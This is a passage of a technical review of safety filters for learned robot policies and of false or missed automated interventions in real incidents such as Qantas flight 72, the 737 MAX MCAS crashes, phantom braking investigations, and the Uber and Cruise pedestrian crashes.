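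A guarantee requires this kind of assumption, but designers can relax the rule that it protects. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses two rules from an international standard for robots that work near people. One requires the robot to be at a complete stop if contact is possible. The other allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below a limit, so the arm can continue slowly instead of stopping. The paper sets this limit at 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away and 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 3 kilograms, these limits correspond to about 0.42 m/s and 0.10 m/s.

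### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

The most damaging interventions may be those that leave the policy unable to choose a suitable action. According to Cao and colleagues, researchers have paid less attention to how a filter should intervene than to how it should detect danger.

Römer and colleagues studied this problem with diffusion policies, which learn from recorded demonstrations. Such a policy starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of actions like the demonstrators'. If a filter pushes the robot arm somewhere no demonstrator went, the policy has no training data on how to continue from there.

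Their method, Path-Consistent Safety Filtering (PACS), only slows or stops the robot along the path that the policy chose:

1. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the software turns it into a path.
2. A planner finds the fastest motion along the path within the robot's limits.
3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter checks a short piece of this motion followed by a stop further along the path. The check passes if the robot breaks no safety rule, even if the person makes the worst possible movement.
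4. If the check passes, the robot carries out the short piece. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed.

The safety proof is the same induction as in Black-Box Simplex, because the robot always has a verified stop in storage.

The researchers first tested PACS in simulation on three tasks, with a ball moving across the table as the obstacle. Each method had 100 runs per task.

| Simulated method | Average success |
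|---|---|
| Direct controller, no filter | 91% |
| PACS planner, filter off | 70% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 69% |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 72% |
| Barrier filter | 4% |

PACS therefore beat the barrier filter by 65 to 68 percentage points. The abstract gives an advantage of up to 68%, but the results section gives 51% for simulation, which doesn't match the 65 to 68 points above. The 51 may be an average of the 65 points in simulation and the 37 points on a real robot.

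The filter itself barely reduced performance, but there was also a 21-point drop between the first two rows. Römer and colleagues think the most likely cause is small errors in converting gripper positions to joint positions. Most of the drop came from one task that demands precision.

In laboratory hardware tests, a Franka arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and fed a printed face with a fork. Across four combinations of policy and task, with 30 runs each, the average success rate was 80% with PACS and 79% without it. The arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time without PACS and never with it. A state was unsafe if a worst-case movement could have led to forbidden contact, so the 56% doesn't measure actual collisions. In the sorting task, the success rate was 80% with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter.

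Braking disturbs the policy less than swerving because it delays the arm without changing its path, so the camera images of the arm still resemble those in the demonstrations. Römer and colleagues plotted the arm's paths and found that the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region the demonstrations covered. The policy usually took a few seconds to recover, if it recovered at all.

They also left speed out of the policy's inputs. If the policy could observe its speed, an unexpected stop might be unfamiliar to it. The advantage of braking therefore depends partly on the policy's design and would probably be smaller in a task where timing matters, such as catching a ball.

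### When policy and filter reach a stalemate

Braking along the path works only if the obstacle eventually moves. If a box blocks the path, the filter stops the arm, the policy outputs much the same path again, and the arm remains stopped. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

A barrier filter can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose a policy drives a robot straight at a wide wall at 1 m/s because the goal is on the other side. With α = 1 per second, the filter limits the approach speed to 0.5 m/s at half a metre from the wall and 0.1 m/s at 10 centimetres, so the robot slows to a creep and effectively stops. The filter chooses the safe command closest to the policy's, so it slows the robot down rather than turning it sideways, even though driving sideways would be safe.

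Whether the robot gets stuck depends on the shape of the obstacle. A slight sideways error is enough to make it slide around a round pillar. Along a flat wall, it slides only to the point nearest the goal and stays there. That stopping point is an example of the extra equilibrium that Kiss and colleagues found on the constraint boundary.

The robot hand of Chuang and colleagues produced something similar on real hardware. Their residual filter earns a reward at every step until the hand drops the object:

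r = 1/(1 + w‖δ‖²/n).

Here δ is the correction, n = 16 is the number of joints, and the operator chooses w. A larger w penalizes corrections more heavily, so the filter changes the policy's commands less. The filter doesn't observe the goal, and its reward doesn't include reaching it. If holding the object still is the surest way to keep hold of it, the reward does little to encourage movement.

In one test, a robot arm swung the hand around while the hand rotated a lightbulb or a rubber duck. The object stayed in the hand in 32 of 40 trials without the filter and 38 of 40 with it. But in 3 of 10 trials with the bulb in the harder of two positions, the filter kept the bulb in the hand but also stopped it from turning.

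The filter's drawback was clearer in a test with the arm still. The hand never dropped the bulb, with or without the filter, but the filter reduced the average number of turns per goal by about 40%, from 1.24 to 0.74 with the palm up and from 0.63 to 0.36 with the palm down.

The main test covered 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours on the real hand. The table gives results for the policy that received the object's position from a motion-capture system. Each run had 50 goals.

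| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Goals reached within a stricter tolerance | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Drops in 1,200 goals | 16 | 4 |
| Average goals reached before the first drop | 31.8 | 42.9 |

Whether this filter cancels the policy's benefit depends on what happens after the hand drops the object. If someone can put the object back, the hand reaches about 4 fewer goals in every 100 with the filter than without it. If a drop ends the job, the hand reaches 35% more goals with the filter.

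### Teaching the policy more than one route

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that braking is too restrictive when the robot has to leave its path to finish the task. Römer and Schoellig worked on both this paper and PACS. The paper's method, InteR-VLA, lets a barrier filter push the arm off its path and prepares the policy for where the arm may end up.

The preparation consists of more varied demonstrations. In one version, people complete the task without an obstacle, along curved paths or paths shifted left or right. In the other, an obstacle blocks the direct path, and people go over it or around either side.

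Huang and colleagues tested this on a real Franka robot arm with two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. Every policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences in results. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task.

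| Model and task | No filter | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, even when it completed the task. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle, but π0.5 completed almost no tasks until it was trained on more varied demonstrations. GR00T N1.5 performed better than π0.5 under the filter when both were trained on the ordinary demonstrations, so how much a filter hurts performance also depends on the policy.

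The filter was still needed after training on varied demonstrations. Huang and colleagues ran the π0.5 policies without it on the sponge task. The policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs, and the one trained on paths around obstacles did so in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

A short proof supports the method by showing that if the new demonstrations are closer than the ordinary ones to the situations a filtered robot meets, a mixture of the two is also closer than the ordinary ones alone. The proof doesn't show that the robot will succeed more often, and its condition is hard to check beforehand because those situations depend on the policy, the filter and the surroundings.

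The results from Huang and colleagues and from Römer and colleagues are compatible. Braking works well for an obstacle that will soon move away, such as a person's hand, but a stationary box requires another route and a policy that can continue the task from that route. Huang and colleagues didn't run PACS on their tasks, and Römer and colleagues didn't test stationary obstacles.

### Whether to train with the filter on

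If interventions disrupt a policy because it was trained without them, an obvious remedy is to leave the filter on during training. Researchers have reported apparently contradictory results from doing this.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for using the same filter in training and deployment. In their game, a four-legged robot has to cross a line that an opponent defends. It loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first train a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. They then train the policy with this filter built into the simulation, so the policy learns which tactics still work after the filter corrects its actions.

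A perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe command and changes no safe one, provably leaves the policy unexploitable by any opponent that also plays safely. If a player had a better safe strategy, the filter would not change it, so the player could have used it in the filtered game too. The study's own filter is a neural network and is imperfect. In simulation, the policy still broke a safety rule in 10–12% of games.

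Wu and colleagues also added the filter to finished policies that had trained without it. In the simulated attack-and-defence game, the best of these won 68.1% of its games without the filter and 46.0% with it. Its share of games without a violation didn't improve (69.7% without the filter and 69.1% with it). The policy trained with the filter won 77.5%. They explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe commands, so the filter intervenes constantly. The effect was mixed in a symmetric version of the game, where adding the filter after training changed win rates by between −4.7 and +7.4 percentage points.

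In pendulum simulations by Phan and colleagues, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command during training, the backup controller substituted its own. The training program recorded the substitute as if the network had chosen it. After a million training steps, the network produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, on average about 15 steps into a 500-step run. When the program instead recorded the network's own command with a large penalty and ended the run safely, the network produced no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs. Both results held for two training algorithms.

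The most important difference is what the policy learns about its own bad commands. In Phan and colleagues' replacement method, the record omitted those commands, so nothing discouraged the policy from issuing them, and the tests then ran without the backup. Wu and colleagues kept the filter on during their tests, so an unsafe proposal had the same consequences as in training. Phan and colleagues' penalty and replacement methods also differed in whether the run continued after a bad command, so the penalty may not explain the whole effect.

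Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested both conditions in one simulation, which makes their results the most useful for settling the dispute. A point-like robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. During training, a barrier filter corrected its velocity, and the reward included the penalty term

min(∇h·u_policy + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u_policy − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where u_safe is the corrected command and σ sets how large a correction has to be before the penalty becomes severe. The first part is negative when the policy's own command breaks the barrier condition. The rest is zero when the filter makes no correction and approaches −1 as the correction grows. The table gives the share of 1,000 test runs in which the robot reached its goal.

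| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained only with the filter does very well while the filter is on, which agrees with Wu and colleagues. Because the policy has come to depend on the filter's corrections, it does worse with the filter off than a policy trained without one, which agrees with Phan and colleagues.

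The penalty accounts for most of the policy's success without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The benefit was clearer when the researchers trained and tested with random disturbances to the robot's motion. In that case, the success rate was 91.7% after training with both the penalty and the filter, and 87.6% with the penalty alone.

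Yang and colleagues propose removing the filter at deployment, partly because noisy sensors make it hard to run on a real humanoid. In their simulation, removing it raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 runs. A penalty teaches the policy to avoid danger in most cases, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that engineers want from a safety layer.

These simulations therefore support training the policy with the filter if the filter will stay on. Retraining the policy still doesn't affect the safety case, as Hobbs and colleagues argue, but the policy's performance now depends on the filter. An engineer who changes the filter, or has to run the machine without it, should retest the policy and may need to retrain it.

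There is much less evidence from hardware. Wu and colleagues ran their policy on a Unitree Go2 robot against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. The robot scored in 7 trials as the attacker and defended successfully in 7 as the defender. The best policy with no filter in training or deployment succeeded in 5 trials as the attacker and 6 as the defender. These differences are small for ten trials, and they didn't test adding the filter after training on the real robot.

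Yang and colleagues ran their policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. It steered around obstacles when the operator's commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. A policy trained without their method stumbled on those stairs. They give no trial counts, and they didn't test the robot with policies trained with only the filter or only the penalty, so the runs don't show how much the filter contributed during training.

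## False interventions in production aircraft and cars

An unnecessary intervention can injure people on an airliner or a freeway, whereas in a laboratory it delays a robot or makes it miss a goal. Official investigators have examined several cases in which a safety layer in daily operation intervened without cause, and one road test in which an attempt to avoid false alarms left a car without automatic braking when it was needed.

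### Two errors and one threshold

A monitor can err by intervening when there is no danger (a false intervention) or by failing to intervene when there is (a missed intervention).

In an invented example, a car's monitor gives each encounter with an object ahead a danger score and brakes if the score is above a threshold. Harmless encounters score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 5. Sensor noise spreads each group's scores around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, so a million encounters include 100 dangerous ones.

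| Threshold | False interventions | Missed interventions | Share of interventions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6,209 | 0.6 | 98% |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 2.3 | 93% |
| 3.5 | 233 | 6.7 | 71% |
| 4.0 | 32 | 15.9 | 27% |

Raising the threshold reduces false interventions but increases missed ones. With a threshold of 3.0, the monitor is right in 99.9% of harmless encounters and 98% of dangerous ones, yet 93% of its interventions are false. Harmless encounters outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a 0.1% error rate on them causes more interventions than the dangerous encounters do.

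The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed intervention is than a false one. Of the four settings, 3.0 is best if a missed intervention is as bad as 1,000 false ones, and 3.5 is best if it is as bad as 100. Only better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. For example, if a better sensor raised the average score of dangerous encounters to 6, a threshold of 4.0 would still give 32 false interventions but only 2.3 missed ones.

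The example assumes that the sensors are noisy but working. A broken sensor can produce a reading far above any sensible threshold, as happened in the aircraft accidents below.

### Qantas flight 72

The flight computers of an Airbus A330 override commands that would take the aircraft outside the conditions in which it can fly safely. For example, they monitor the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift, so the computers push the nose down before that happens.

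On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) gives this chain of events:

1. One of the aircraft's three air data units began to send out brief wrong values, or spikes, marked as valid. It had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another.
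2. The flight computers compared the three units' angles of attack. Normally they used the average from units 1 and 2. If either differed significantly from the other two readings, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.
3. Unit 1 produced spikes 1.2 seconds apart, a pattern the computers couldn't handle. One spike started the 1.2-second period, and another got through at the end of it.
4. The computers pushed the nose down in response to the false angle.

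The captain was flying by hand because the autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier. He pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in total. The drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, though less sharply.

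The crew had good evidence of a sensor fault before the first drop. They were getting stall and overspeed warnings at the same time, and the captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady. The captain therefore flew by the steady instruments. But according to the ATSB, no cockpit message indicated a problem with the flight controls, and the captain could not override the computers during those 2 seconds. After the second drop, the crew saw a message that the protections were no longer working. They landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 47 minutes later.

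Airbus gave crews a procedure for this fault and then redesigned the calculation. The maker of the air data unit improved the unit's fault detection. Peer reviews, simulations and a safety assessment had failed to reveal the flaw during development in 1991 and 1992. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for an event of this severity, so a check can meet its reliability target and still fail badly on a pattern that nobody thought to test.

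### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Albright (2019) explains in *Case Study Lion Air 610* that these engines would have made the aircraft unstable in some rare flight conditions, and that Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

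Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, reconstructs the flight. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain corrected this with a switch on the control column, which stopped MCAS for five seconds before it pushed the nose down again. The cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

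Each activation could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, but this limit did not cap the total, because every correction by the pilot allowed another activation. If a pilot undid only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the tail would be 3 degrees out of place after three cycles.

The crew could have used two switches to cut power to the tail's electric motor. Another crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor also caused a false stall warning and unreliable speed readings. Boeing had followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and had not examined repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The KNKT concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were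 wrong.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault in the sensor, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit it. In either case, MCAS did not compare the reading with that of the working sensor on the other side of the nose.

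Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. The US Federal Aviation Administration let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made three main changes to MCAS:

- It compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can't tilt the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

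With only two sensors, the MCAS software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong. Detecting the disagreement is enough because a trained crew can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Boeing also had to add MCAS to pilot training.

### Phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car brakes with no obstacle ahead. The term covers two different faults. In one, automatic emergency braking, a safety layer, overrides the driver by mistake. In the other, the adaptive cruise control or driver-assistance system already controlling the speed slows the car for no reason, and no safety layer intervenes.

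The best-known investigation concerned the second fault. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened it in February 2022 after 354 complaints, and it covered an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Complaints had reached 758 by May, according to a letter from NHTSA to Tesla (2022). The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars, with 1,182 complaints to NHTSA, 25,731 reports to Tesla and no crashes.

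NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), states that the unexpected braking in Teslas occurred only while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on, and was separate from emergency braking. Cars at highway speed typically slowed by 10–20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

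The small loss of speed, 10–20 mph, helps explain why nobody crashed. If the driver behind copies the braking 1.5 seconds late, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay, which is 7 to 13 metres. In a full emergency stop from 67 mph, it would shrink by 45 metres. NHTSA also pointed out that drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator.

False emergency braking has a worse record. NHTSA's largest case, on Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System, began in 2022 with 278 complaints and covered 1,732,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). In April 2024 the agency widened the case to about 3 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can demand a recall. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a case about two other Honda models, which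 the agency upgraded in January 2025.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports, without duplicates | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (driver assistance) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (emergency braking) | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport (emergency braking) | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |

The CR-V and Accord figures come from Carrier Management (2024), which calls all 2,876 reports consumer complaints. NHTSA itself had received 1,294, so the larger number probably includes Honda's own records. The agency linked 93 injury incidents to these two models.

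These reports don't give an intervention rate, because nobody recorded how often the cars braked correctly and the number of reports depends on publicity as well as on faults. NHTSA found that complaints about Tesla rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Honda suggested that some owners had misunderstood the system, while many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal. The contrast in crashes still suggests that the strength of a false intervention matters at least as much as its frequency.

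The October 2021 recall that prompted some of the Tesla complaints did involve emergency braking. It covered 11,704 cars running a test version of Full Self-Driving. According to Tesla's filing with NHTSA, a software update could break communication between two computer chips when a car woke from standby. The neural networks that processed the camera images then ran less consistently and could produce wrong speed estimates for other vehicles, which could trigger false warnings and false emergency braking. Tesla switched off emergency braking on affected cars until it had corrected the software, and knew of no crashes or injuries. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of a fault in a learned component triggering a safety layer.

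### The US emergency-braking rule

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which will make automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when the collision would be with a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

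Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reported that several carmakers and suppliers objected that the higher speeds would cause more false braking. They had a financial interest in a weaker rule, but physics partly supports their objection. To stop for a stationary car with a deceleration of 8 m/s², a vehicle has to start braking 0.7 seconds before it would reach the car at 25 mph, and 1.7 seconds before at 62 mph. To avoid the car by moving 2 metres sideways with an acceleration of 5 m/s², a driver needs only 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 62 mph, the brakes therefore have to act while a driver who is about to change lanes can still look exactly like one who is about to crash.

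NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* includes two tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over the kind of steel plate that covers trenches at roadworks and reflects radar strongly. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. Automatic braking may add no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration in either test.

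These tests can catch a system that brakes hard at every steel plate, but they can't measure how often a rare fault occurs. A car that brakes falsely in one run out of five still has an 11% chance of completing ten runs in a row without doing so. To show with 95% confidence that false braking happens in fewer than one encounter in a million, a tester would need about 3 million encounters with no false braking, and only data from ordinary driving can provide that many.

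The automatic emergency braking rule is in force, but carmakers don't have to comply yet. NHTSA made small changes in November 2024 and rejected the industry's other requests. The main trade association went to court in January 2025. Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the court had put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which 2025 models didn't consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its risks.

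A two-year delay would also cause harm. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives saved a year gives some idea of what is at stake, although many new cars already have weaker versions of the system. An equally careful estimate of the harm from false braking would make it much easier to compare with the harm from delay.

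### The missed intervention in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, in a supervised field test with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

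| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | It kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and discarded her previous positions each time |
| 1.2 s | It predicted a collision and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
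| 0.02 s | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". Its engineers had been getting false alarms and wanted to avoid violent braking or swerving for dangers that weren't there. During the delay, the system could check the danger and the operator could take over. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system would brake hard. Otherwise it would only slow gently and alert the operator, the last backup, who in this case had been looking at a phone.

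The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber's setup disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. The radars of the two systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its emergency braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

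When the one-second delay began, the car was moving at about 19 m/s (43 mph) and was about 23 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, braking at a steady 7 m/s² from there would have reduced the impact speed to about 6.5 m/s (15 mph), compared with the actual 39 mph. The earlier classification errors mattered even more, because braking three seconds before impact would have stopped the car well short of the point of impact.

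The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as one of the contributing factors. Uber later removed the delay and changed its radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

### What carries over to learned policies

These safety layers mostly overrode people, and the main controller in Tempe combined learned and conventional software. The sensor faults would have been the same with a neural network in charge. A safety layer doesn't depend on how the policy works inside, but a bad measurement can cause errors in both. If a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same network won't brake for them.

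Shared faults also make redundancy less effective. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. If just 1% of failures affect both sensors, for example because they share a power supply, both fail together about once in 10 million hours, or 1,000 times as often.

The other lesson is that a backup controller with full authority over a robot or drone needs a check on its inputs and commands, preferably one that uses different sensors. In the aircraft, software could push the nose down against the pilots' commands, and no independent device checked whether this made sense. A backup controller without such a check could do similar damage. The check can be simple, because it only has to detect that something doesn't fit, not control the machine.

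The captain of flight 72 noticed that the displays disagreed and changed to other instruments, and Tesla drivers pressed the accelerator. A learned policy can do neither unless its designers prepared it for a false intervention. It also won't report the problem afterwards, so engineers have to record every intervention along with the sensor readings behind it.

MCAS can switch itself off when its sensors disagree because the pilots are qualified to fly without it. Shutting off the safety layer is a weaker option for a machine run by a learned policy, which has no such qualification. If the monitor fails, the machine should slow down, stop or land, if it can do so without the faulty sensor.

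The share of interventions that are false may also be quite different. In the opening example, with a threshold of 3.0, 93% of interventions are false when danger arises in one encounter in 10,000. If a reckless policy got into danger in one encounter in 100, only 12% would be false. A cautious policy would produce figures closer to a careful driver's. To judge a monitor by this percentage, an engineer needs to know how often the policy gets into danger.

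### Defences and their costs

Additional sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Radar doesn't detect the shadows that can fool a camera, and a camera can show that a steel plate with a strong radar reflection is flat. The designer still has to choose how to combine the sensors. If each of two sensors misses 2% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless encounters, and their errors are independent, a system that intervenes when either sensor reports a danger misses 0.04% of dangers and intervenes falsely in about 0.2% of harmless encounters. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false interventions to 0.0001% but raises missed dangers to about 4%.

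| Rule for braking | Dangers missed | False alarms in harmless encounters |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both sensors must agree | 4% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.04% | 1 in 500 |

Here, requiring both sensors to agree cuts false alarms by a factor of 1,000 and only doubles the misses. With three sensors, the designer can also use a majority vote, which keeps the layer on when one sensor is faulty.

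A plausibility check rejects readings that are physically impossible or contradict other measurements. For example, an airliner in smooth cruise can't change its angle of attack by tens of degrees and back within a fraction of a second. Checks that depend on timing need particular care. The A330's 1.2-second hold and Uber's one-second delay were both meant to keep brief errors from causing a violent response. The A330 still reacted to false readings because the errors recurred at an interval the hold didn't protect against, while Uber's delay blocked the response to a real danger. Waiting for three consecutive readings at 20 a second takes only a tenth of a second, or 2 metres at 20 m/s, which a designer can add to the stopping distance. A full second would add 20 metres.

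Limited authority reduces the harm from false interventions that get past the checks. The limit has to cover the total effect, as the original MCAS showed, and it also weakens the response to real danger. One compromise is to intervene gently until the monitor confirms the danger. In the rough calculation for Tempe, braking at 3 m/s² during the one-second delay and at 7 m/s² afterward would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph, which is better than 39 mph but much worse than if the car had braked hard at once. If the danger had been false, the gentle braking would have done little harm, because braking at 3 m/s² for a second slows a car by less than 7 mph.

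An off switch helps only someone who can recognise the fault in time and control the machine without the layer. The first 737 MAX crew did not identify the fault, and the second could no longer move the tail by hand. Switching a layer off also removes its protection against real danger, as happened in Tempe. For that reason, Auto GCAS is designed to put avoiding nuisance activations ahead of preventing collisions. NHTSA's 2026 proposal includes a procedure to verify that an emergency-braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. On a machine without a driver, the alert has to go to software that can bring the machine to a safe stop.

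## Backup actions that cause harm

Even when a monitor is right to intervene, the backup's action can be wrong for the situation. Most backups stop the machine or put it in another simple state, such as a level hover, because their designers assume that state is safe. That is true for a robot that stops in front of a wall in an empty room, but if a car stops in a freeway lane, a truck may hit it from behind.

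### Minimal risk condition

The driving industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a backup tries to reach. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates how safe this state is. Under SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, it means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level available.

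Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained. The ranking appears in a technical analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Level | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Full, with a fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
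| 3 | Reduced | Pull over and park |
| 4 | Secondary driving system only | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Primary driving system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

A self-driving car stops sooner when it has lost more of its abilities. This is sensible, but NHTSA reviewed cases of immobilized Cruise cars and found that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood (*ODI Resume*, 2024). None of those stoppages had caused a crash or an injury, but they blocked traffic, which gave Cruise a reason to prefer pulling over.

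### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing an intersection next to a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Exponent used the Cruise car's recordings to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
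| −0.78 s | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, when the car was about 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car began to send braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | It hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then ran over her |
| 1.78 s | It stopped |
| 1.83 s | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slipped because her body resisted the motion |
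| 5.8 s | The difference between the wheels' rotation registered as a fault, and the car began to stop |
| 8.8 s | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

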